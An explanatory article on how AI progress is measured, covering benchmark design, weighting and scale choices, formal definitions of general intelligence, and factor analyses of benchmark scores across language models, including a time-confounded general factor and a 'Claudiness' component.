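# Is AI progress one quantity or many? How improvement in AI systems is measured across abilities and uses

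## What it means for an AI system to improve

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that newer systems can do things that older systems could not, or do the same things better. Developers, outside researchers and journalists follow it mainly through tests. They give a system a set of tasks, score the results, and compare the score with those of earlier systems, competitors and sometimes people. Most of these systems are now large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or operate a computer.

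Google's model Gemini 3 was released with a table of nineteen varied tests on which it led the field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, opens its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* with this example. ("Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.) Summarising such a table by calling the new model "more capable" treats capability as a single quantity. If it is, a better score in mathematics is some reason to expect better legal drafting, and a forecaster can project a single trend. Otherwise, each ability needs its own measurements and its own forecast.

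### Scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, describes the usual form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Testers give a system a set of inputs whose correct outcomes they already know, then score its outputs. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because everyone faces the same test, anyone can repeat it, and running it costs little.

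A capability is what a system can do across a whole class of tasks, such as finding faults in software. Testers cannot observe it directly. They see, say, 63 correct answers out of 100 and infer how the system would do on the many similar problems that are not on the test. That inference can be wrong. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, where the winning models are often too specialised for the competition to be used on the real version of the problem.

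The harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines which tools the model can call, what notes it can keep, how its instructions are worded, and how many attempts it gets. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will usually solve more programming problems than the same model answering in one go. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and it can rise between two dates because of a change in either.

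Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Language models learn from text across the web, which may include the benchmark itself or a forum thread discussing its solutions. Contamination can raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders can rarely rule it out because, as Epoch AI points out, they do not know what the training data contained.

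Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If five systems score between 96% and 98%, and a handful of the questions have faulty answer keys, the order among the five is mostly noise. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that a score of zero seldom means complete inability and that 100% seldom means mastery. Scores that flatten out near the top of an old benchmark are therefore not evidence that AI progress has slowed.

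The last basic term, jaggedness, is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with a human's. The Indian Express gives two examples. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. A few months later, a Sri Lankan software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe this pattern. He contrasted it with the human brain, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving grow together from birth to adulthood.

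It is easy to read too much into the jaggedness of AI abilities. They look jagged relative to the human profile, which is only the default frame of reference. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates this with an imaginary bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious. AI systems could also all have much the same jagged profile. A single scale could then still rank them against each other, even though no single scale could fairly compare them with people.

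### When one system is better than another

"Better" has a clear meaning when one system beats another on every task. Suppose system B scores 70 on a coding benchmark and 65 on a computer-use benchmark, which tests whether a system can operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. A system that scores 95 and 70 is better than B on these tests, no matter how much importance we give to coding.

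Suppose system A scores 90 on coding and 40 on computer use, while system B scores 70 and 65. To say which is better overall, we have to decide how much each benchmark counts. If coding has weight w and computer use has the remaining 1 − w, A's average is 40 + 50w and B's is 65 + 5w. A's average is higher only when w is more than 25/45, or about 56%.

| Weight on coding | A's average | B's average | Leader |
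| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 55.0 | 66.5 | B |
| 50% | 65.0 | 67.5 | B |
| about 56% | 67.8 | 67.8 | tie |
| 70% | 75.0 | 68.5 | A |

A software company and a firm that wants to automate its paperwork can both be right to rank A and B differently, and further testing on these two benchmarks would not settle their disagreement. Psychologists face the same difficulty with human intelligence tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that there is no canonical answer to how heavily a measure of general ability should weigh mathematics against verbal performance.

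Even when every benchmark gets the same weight, whoever chose the benchmarks has decided how much each ability counts. If someone adds a second coding benchmark on which A and B again score 90 and 70, coding makes up two thirds of the equally weighted average. Neither system has changed, but A now leads by 73.3 to 68.3.

### The size of a gain

Even if everyone agreed on the benchmark and cared about nothing else, it would still be unclear how to compare two improvements on it. Suppose one system's score rises from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 98%. The first rise is larger in percentage points, 10 against 8.

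Statisticians often use another scale, log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50% to 60% raises the ratio from 1 to 1.5 and the log-odds from 0 to 0.41. Going from 90% to 98% raises the ratio from 9 to 49 and the log-odds by about 1.7, roughly four times as much. Counting failures helps show why. The first improvement cuts failures by a fifth, from 50 in a hundred to 40, while the second cuts them by four fifths, from 10 to 2.

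Whether progress seems to speed up or slow down also depends on the scale. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 90% on a test. In percentage points, the gains are 25 and then 15, so progress is slowing. In log-odds, both gains are about 1.1, so progress is steady. In plain odds, which rise from 1 to 3 to 9, the gains are 2 and then 6, so progress is accelerating.

The appropriate scale depends on what people want from the ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares an autopilot with a system for making scientific breakthroughs. For the autopilot, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, since anything less reliable is useless. For the scientific system, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and further gains would be a bonus. Users would like an interval scale, on which each unit represents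 the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. The essay argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores usually rank systems in the right order, but they do not measure how much better one system is than another. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, that is some evidence that the first is the better mathematician, but not that they are 50% better.

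More elaborate measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about forty benchmarks into one scale, and the spacing between its scores depends partly on an assumed curve. The time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, rises exponentially when plotted in minutes but roughly in a straight line when plotted in logarithms of minutes.

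### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that AI progress is one quantity can mean at least four things:

- Systems rank alike on all tasks, so that the leader in coding also leads in law, vision and everything else.
- All abilities rise at the same speed.
- One cause drives all the abilities.
- One number is enough for making decisions about AI systems.

People confuse these claims, but each can be true without the others. A developer might release a model every year that beats its predecessor on all tasks, gaining 20 points in coding but only 2 in reading charts. The models would rank in the same order on every task, even though the abilities improved at very different speeds. The size of that difference depends on the scale, so a claim that abilities improve at equal speeds is only as good as the units used to measure them. Another developer might have ten separate teams, one for each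 ability, all equally well funded and equally successful. The abilities would then rise together without a common cause, and if one team lost its funding, its ability would stall while the other nine kept improving.

Whether a single number is enough depends largely on the decision being made. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs to know how often the software misses a fracture. Even if one underlying ability drove all AI progress, the hospital could only roughly estimate that rate from a general score. A company that buys a system solely to write code in one programming language can manage with one number, the system's success rate on that kind of code, even if AI abilities have nothing in common with one another.

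*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the least bad summary for broader decisions may be economic. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, but not how much capability it adds.

### Why scores might rise together

The claim about causes is the hardest of the four to test, because very different causes can produce the same pattern of scores. Epoch AI describes two possibilities.

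On the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. That ability is the only thing developers can improve, and doing so makes the model better at everything. On the contingent explanation, models can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. The scores still go up together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

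AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game go, played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Large language models later overtook specialised models on one language task after another, although they had been trained on little more than next-word prediction over barely filtered web text and nobody had built them for those particular tasks. The deep explanation predicts this kind of broad improvement.

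Benchmark scores could rise together because one underlying ability is improving or because developers are improving many abilities separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that, to a first approximation, the scores look the same in either case, since each new model scores higher than the last on nearly everything. On a task that no developer has worked on, however, a new model should improve if one ability drives everything, but hardly at all if developers are raising abilities one by one.

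The essay therefore proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that tests something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general trend. It names two obstacles. People outside the AI companies can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also tend to get more attention, which skews the sample.

Whether AI abilities improve together because of a shared underlying ability or because developers work on each one matters most for forecasts. If targeted work explains the improvement (the "contingent" explanation), developers could keep raising every benchmark, given the right training data and enough computing power, but they would have to pay for each improvement. Broad progress would then last only as long as growth and investment funded it. If a shared ability explains it (the "deep" explanation), some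 gains would come without that extra spending. These explanations are extremes, and a mixture of the two is possible.

### Generality as a weighted sum

Both explanations assume that a list of abilities has already been chosen. A more ambitious approach is to define general ability mathematically over every possible task, so that nobody has to choose a list. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt. It starts from the informal idea, drawn from many expert definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

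In their framework, an agent (any system that acts) sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. The best policy with fair coins is to guess 1 every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent would notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form. The agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward there, which the definition caps at 1.

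There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average over them is impossible. Some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and Υ is its "universal intelligence". K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest description is 20 bits longer counts about a million times less. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that reasons this way does well on average under these weights.

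The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere, so its total is very low. A crude learning program that only keeps statistics on which actions earned rewards in which situations would outscore it. Legg and Hutter give no estimate for humans and leave open whether people would outscore some learning algorithms. No one can run the measure as a test, because no program can compute K in general.

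The weights depend on the choice of programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine, because the length of the shortest program varies with the language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a constant number of bits, which doesn't matter when the only question is whether a long string is complex. In the formula above, though, the added bits appear in the exponent and change the weight by a multiplying factor, which can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines, but they had no principled way to choose the right reference machine.

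Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of weights gives it almost the maximum score. Their proof puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that attains the highest possible score under its own weights, can score close to zero under others. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

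One agent would clearly be better than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They also proved that no agent meets this standard against any other when all computable environments are counted, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly the choice on which it differs from its rival.

This result concerns the worst case. It relies on reference machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural, and the existence of a weighting that ranks a do-nothing agent highest does not make all weightings equally reasonable. Leike and Hutter try to exclude the bad machines by requiring the reference machine to be simple, but simplicity must also be measured relative to some machine, and mathematics has so far not determined which weights to use.

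Later work makes the choice of weights explicit. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a "weighted intelligence measure" for every set of non-negative weights on environments, and Legg and Hutter's measure is one of these. The comparison of A and B is the same construction with two environments. Legg and Hutter's weights strongly favor simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in those of 100 bits or fewer.

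### Generality as efficient learning

Chollet objects to judging intelligence by performance, a more basic issue than the choice of weights. Skill at a task depends heavily on a system's prior knowledge and training. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle anything new.

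Chess shows why people find this counterintuitive. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and the skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program may play well using a method that works only for chess. On his account, the intelligence in that case belongs to the researchers who wrote the program.

He defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

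value of the task × (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors measure how much of a solution the system contained before training. Experience measures how much relevant, new information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how much the behaviour required in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training; it is zero when memorising the training cases would be enough. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty and value, and both started with a tenth of the solution. One needed experience amounting to three tenths of the solution, and the other needed seven tenths. The denominators, which add priors and experience, are 0.4 and 0.8. The first system therefore scores twice as high on this measure, although a benchmark would give both the same result.

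On this definition, a higher score can reflect two kinds of improvement. A developer may have collected more examples of the tested task, which raises skill but not learning ability, or may have built a system that learns more from the same examples. Only the second kind gives much reason to expect gains on tasks that nobody prepared for. Chollet still made this distinction in 2026. Arguing that current systems lack general intelligence, he said of AI, "What it has is a lot of different skills," The Indian Express reported.

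Legg and Hutter considered efficiency but left most of it out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human. That argument is about computing resources, while Chollet's formula is about information. Legg and Hutter's measure does favor an agent that learns from few observations, because it starts collecting rewards sooner. The two measures differ more over knowledge that a system has from the start, which earns full credit in Legg and Hutter's measure but counts against the system in Chollet's.

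Chollet's definition still depends on weights, because it includes a value term for how much a given level of skill at each task matters. He calls this the definition's "subjective frame of reference". He deliberately sets it by reference to people, putting high value on tasks that matter to humans and none on tasks irrelevant to human experience, and he rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. Priors, experience and generalization difficulty are all defined using the same kind of shortest-program length, which no one can compute, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, at a fixed level of skill.

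His own approximation is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which the test-taker must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, acknowledges that a standard based on learning efficiency is hard to meet by adding training data. It also warns that a benchmark that tests learning efficiency through one type of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that type of puzzle, which developers can then raise like any other skill.

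## Correlations between benchmark scores

If models rank in much the same order on every benchmark, the weight given to each ability matters less, because almost any weighting produces the same overall ranking. Researchers can check this by applying methods that psychologists developed for human tests to published benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying variable, g, for general intelligence. The same methods nearly always produce a general factor for AI too, but it is difficult to work out what that factor means.

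### Principal components, step by step

Principal component analysis takes a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and condenses the columns into a few. The analyst first standardises the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. This puts the benchmarks on the same scale, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the average, across models, of the product of their standardised scores, and it runs from −1 to 1.

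The analyst then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and statisticians call its variance an eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, since each benchmark contributes a variance of 1. Dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

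Suppose a table has two coding benchmarks and two law benchmarks.

| Correlations between benchmarks | Eigenvalues | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 for every pair | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 85% |
| 0.8 within a subject, 0.2 across subjects | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 55% |

In both rows, the first component weights the four benchmarks equally, so it amounts to a model's average score. It accounts for most of the variance when every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8. When coding and law correlate at only 0.2, the second component accounts for another 35% of the variance. Its weights are positive on coding and negative on law, so it separates models that specialize in coding from those that specialize in law.

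If every pair of p benchmarks correlates at r, the first principal component's share of the variance is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. Finding a dominant first component therefore adds little to knowing that the average correlation is high.

### Factor analysis and the number of factors

Principal component analysis only summarises scores. Factor analysis adds an assumption about how they arise, namely that each score is the sum of a part due to shared, unobserved variables, the factors, and a part peculiar to the benchmark. With a single factor f, the standardised score on benchmark j is

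z_j = λ_j · f + ε_j,

where λ_j is the benchmark's loading on the factor and ε_j is the peculiar part, which includes noise. Two benchmarks then correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. In practice the analyst knows the correlations and has a computer find the loadings that reproduce them best.

The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% specific to the benchmark. Many studies report a factor's share of the "common variance", which excludes these specific parts, so the figure is not comparable with a principal component's share of all the variance. When there are several factors, different sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Analysts choose among them by "rotating" the factors until each benchmark loads mainly on one, and they often allow the factors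 to correlate.

The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. In small samples the rule keeps too many components, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the benchmarks have nothing in common.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn published in 1965, corrects for chance. The analyst generates thousands of random tables with the same numbers of rows and columns, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the table. With five benchmarks, Krakauer put the threshold for the largest eigenvalue at 2.06 for 19 models and 2.91 for seven, so with seven models a factor that explains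 58% of the variance could be due to chance.

### What the early studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 GPT-3-era language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, the team identified three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language-modelling one. The team acknowledged that the statistical fit was poor because the sample of models was so small.

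David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and one dominant factor, which Krakauer says explains about 66% of the variance. They thought this factor resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components to forecast scores. Within a family of models, these components rise predictably with the computing power used in training, so a few of them can predict how a larger model in the family will do on other tasks.

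Epoch AI keeps a matrix of rank correlations between the benchmarks it follows. Rank correlations compare only the order of the models, so differences in the benchmarks' units do not matter. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch AI's write-up swaps the last two figures, but its summary and argument fit the order given here.) If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 80% of the time. At 0.68, they agree about 75% of the time.

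The benchmarks produce close to a single ranking of models. A quarter of the comparisons between models come out differently on a benchmark in another subject, and most of this disagreement remains between benchmarks in the same subject. Some of it must be noise, since two benchmarks can share as few as five models.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to an average score. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

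The second component had positive weights on benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights on benchmarks of video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the essay's author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

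A second component almost has to look like a trade-off. It must be uncorrelated with the first, so if the first has only positive weights, the second has both positive and negative weights. The negative weight on mathematics means that these Claude models did worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest, though they may still have done well.

The statistical evidence for Claudiness is weak. Its eigenvalue was borderline in the parallel analysis, and many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. The component is still hard to dismiss because it matches what outsiders know of Anthropic's priorities. The company concentrated on coding and on agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and its models stood out in those areas but not in advanced mathematics.

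### How time alone can create a general factor

Newer models tend to score higher than older ones on every benchmark. This is enough to produce a general factor, even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. For example, if four new models all outscore four old ones on every benchmark, the scores will be positively correlated across the eight models, even if they are uncorrelated within each generation.

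| Models | Scores in coding and law | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old generation | (35, 35), (35, 45), (45, 35), (45, 45) | 0 |
| New generation | (65, 65), (65, 75), (75, 65), (75, 75) | 0 |
| All eight together | | 0.9 |

Among the old models, coding scores don't predict law scores, because one of the two better coders is good at law and the other is not. The same is true among the new models. But coding and law scores correlate at 0.9 when the old and new models are pooled.

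Within a generation, each score lies 5 points from the generation's average, which gives a variance of 25. The generation averages, 40 and 70, each lie 15 points from the overall average of 55, which gives a variance of 225. The covariance of the two skills is also 225, because only the difference between generations contributes to it. The correlation is the covariance divided by the total variance, or 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9.

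In a principal component analysis of the eight models, the first component would explain 95% of the variance. With twelve such skills, all unrelated within a generation, it would still explain 91%. Parallel analysis does not correct for this, because its random tables contain no generations, and any shared trend easily produces a larger first component than they do.

Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. The column for METR's time horizon covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in the same order on almost any test. The column for Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that their ranking can differ between benchmarks. Columns that span many years will correlate highly with each other for that reason alone.

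Model size can have the same effect. If large models beat small ones at everything because their developers spent more on every part of their training, a table that includes both will show a general factor even when every model came out in the same month.

### Taking out model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard of freely downloadable models, which lists each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The scores came from 19 groups of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change places. To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted to each group an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size. He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across the groups.

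The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, so size accounts for a good part of the correlation, but most of it remains. This fits poorly with Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. A reader could respond in his defence that parameter counts are a crude measure of what went into a model. Two models of equal size may have learned from very different amounts of text, and the better-trained one would tend to win on every task.

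In Kearns's thesis, one factor had 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor analysis, but the largest factor in his preferred model had only 41%. The drop came from converting the scores to a log-odds scale, corrected for guessing. His preferred model also includes size, but when he made the conversion and left size out, the largest factor again had 41%. A later study by Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford at first attributed the drop to size, as most readers would.

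### Taking out time

Krakauer's main table has 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. To remove the time trend, he then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The benchmarks still all correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance.

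The other way is to compare models released close together. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as a real decline. He argues that developers had all been using the same approach, training larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise. The share was 64% from September 2024 on, but that figure comes from four models and four benchmarks.

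Two groups of seven models are weak evidence for a trend, and Krakauer himself calls the results provisional. Saturation could also explain the trend, because noisy differences near the top of a benchmark lower its correlations with the others. The finding that 77% remained among models released within six months of each other is better supported. Release date cannot explain much of that 77%, though differences in size and budget still could.

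Krakauer also subtracted the first component. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he takes as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the negative average is an artefact of the subtraction. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal spread, this alone forces an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate science, as did arithmetic with short programs.

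### Zhu's two tests of one leaderboard

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful study of recent models. It uses a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a testing company that tests every model with the same software. Ninety-six entries, from 89 distinct models, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each entry is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning.

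Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, which covers professional tasks; a test of working at a computer's command line; and two tests of customer-service agents. The other eight cover science, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu asked whether the four work benchmarks measure anything a general score does not. He wrote down four hypotheses and their pass marks about an hour before taking the snapshot, but the leaderboard was already public, and the evidence for the timing is his own computer's file record.

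One dimension dominates. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, or 79.4% of the total variance, against a random level of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its random level of 1.57, so parallel analysis supported only one factor. A single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the largest was, though no rule required that number. The largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

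Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, which he recorded as a failure because his test required a drop of 15.

The uncertainty in the drop matters more than the near miss. When Zhu repeatedly redrew the 96 entries at random, with replacement, and recalculated the drop, the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points. The data are compatible with release date contributing nothing to the factor's dominance or contributing a great deal. The drop was 24.1 points with one entry per model and 16.5 points for the 58 entries with known training compute. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because the date trend includes real progress. If a single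 ability drove all scores and rose steadily, subtracting the trend would remove much of its effect from the scores.

After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again supported only one factor, so the work benchmarks did not form their own group. In the three-factor version, however, all four loaded mainly on a factor that Zhu describes as agentic and work-like, while the other two factors captured academic knowledge and hard physics. Two benchmarks from outside the work group, one of command-line coding and one of factual knowledge, also loaded heavily on the work-like factor. The factors correlated at about 0.7, so they look more like branches of one ability than separate abilities.

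Zhu tested whether a richer description of a model predicts its score on a hidden benchmark better than its average does. He hid one work benchmark at a time and fitted the factors to the other eleven, using four fifths of the entries. He then predicted the hidden scores of the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every entry had a prediction.

Predicting the average score for every model gives a mean squared error of about 1 on the standardised scores. Using each model's mean score on the other benchmarks reduced the error to about 0.23, which means it predicted 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors reduced the error to about 0.19 and predicted 81% of the variation. The difference in error was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Three factors also gave better predictions on seven of the eight other benchmarks.

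That gain appears with linear methods, which fitted the data best. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors gave worse predictions than the average did, by 0.23 and 0.18, and Zhu had not specified in his plan which method would count. He also left the other work benchmarks in the table when he hid one of them, so some of the gain may come from closely related benchmarks, such as one command-line test helping to predict another.

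### Why the tests disagree about the number of factors

Zhu's two tests give different answers because they set different standards. A second factor passes the structural test only if it is large, whereas any improvement in predictions counts in its favor in the predictive test. Zhu's largest eigenvalue accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second component needed 64% of that remainder to exceed its random level of 1.57. It had 37%, four times the average for those eleven components. A dimension of that size may well be real and useful.

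Krakauer's analyses are an extreme case of this problem. He applied parallel analysis to seven tables, and it never retained a second component. In six of them, it could not have retained one. For his later group of seven models, the largest eigenvalue left 1.13 units of variance for the other four components combined, but a second component needed 1.80. The result is therefore not evidence for or against a second ability.

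Studies use such different rules and samples that their reported numbers of factors are hardly comparable. Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026), whose results Zhu summarises, found eight factors.

| Study | Models or entries | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Factors kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |
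| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 |

Eight factors from 60 models is less impressive than it sounds. A standard formula for random tables predicts that 60 models with unrelated scores on 44 benchmarks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, and Kaiser's rule would keep all 18. Kearns's five factors come from thousands of models. Chance correlations almost vanish in a sample that large, so even small factors are detectable. On Zhu's table, the Bayesian information criterion, another common rule, favours four factors, while parallel analysis supports only one.

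The largest factor's share of the variance is also unstable. When Zhu converted his percentage scores to log-odds, it rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, whereas a similar conversion had cut Kearns's figure from 72% to 41%. The claim that a general factor "explains three quarters" of AI performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of units and extraction method. All these studies agree, however, that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly and that one number captures most of the differences among models.

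### What a general factor can show about causes

Both of Epoch AI's explanations predict a general factor, so finding such a factor does little to decide between them. The factor is an estimate of the underlying ability under the deep explanation, but a result of time and money under the contingent one, as in the table of eight models.

Psychologists have argued over the same point for a century. Godfrey Thomson objected to Spearman in 1916 that a general factor also arises if tests draw on overlapping samples of many small, independent abilities. If there are 100 such abilities and each test uses 80 picked at random, two tests will share 64 on average and correlate at 64/80, or 0.8, even though no general ability exists. Language models could be similar. Learning to keep track of a long list of conditions might help them with contracts, programs and proofs. Such an improvement would help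 with many tasks but not all, which puts it between the two explanations.

The variation left over after the general factor is more informative. If the deep explanation were entirely correct, this variation would be noise, unrelated to a benchmark's subject or a model's developer. But benchmarks in the same category correlate more strongly than benchmarks in different ones, and Claudiness separates the models of two companies. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation. It fits a mixed explanation equally well, in which a shared ability raises scores on most benchmarks and extra work raises some of them further.

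In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers that more than 4,000 open models gave to individual questions on six benchmarks. In their preferred statistical model, each answer depends on a general ability and on one specific to the benchmark. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about one unit higher on the general ability, but size made almost no difference to the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training in the chat format was associated with a gain of 1.8 units on that ability and a slight loss on the general one.

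Developers could apparently improve instruction-following without improving everything else, which would be impossible under the pure deep explanation. Hardy and colleagues compared finished models rather than training their own, so the evidence is observational. Models with chat training may differ from the rest in other ways, although the analysis accounted for each model's size and who submitted it.

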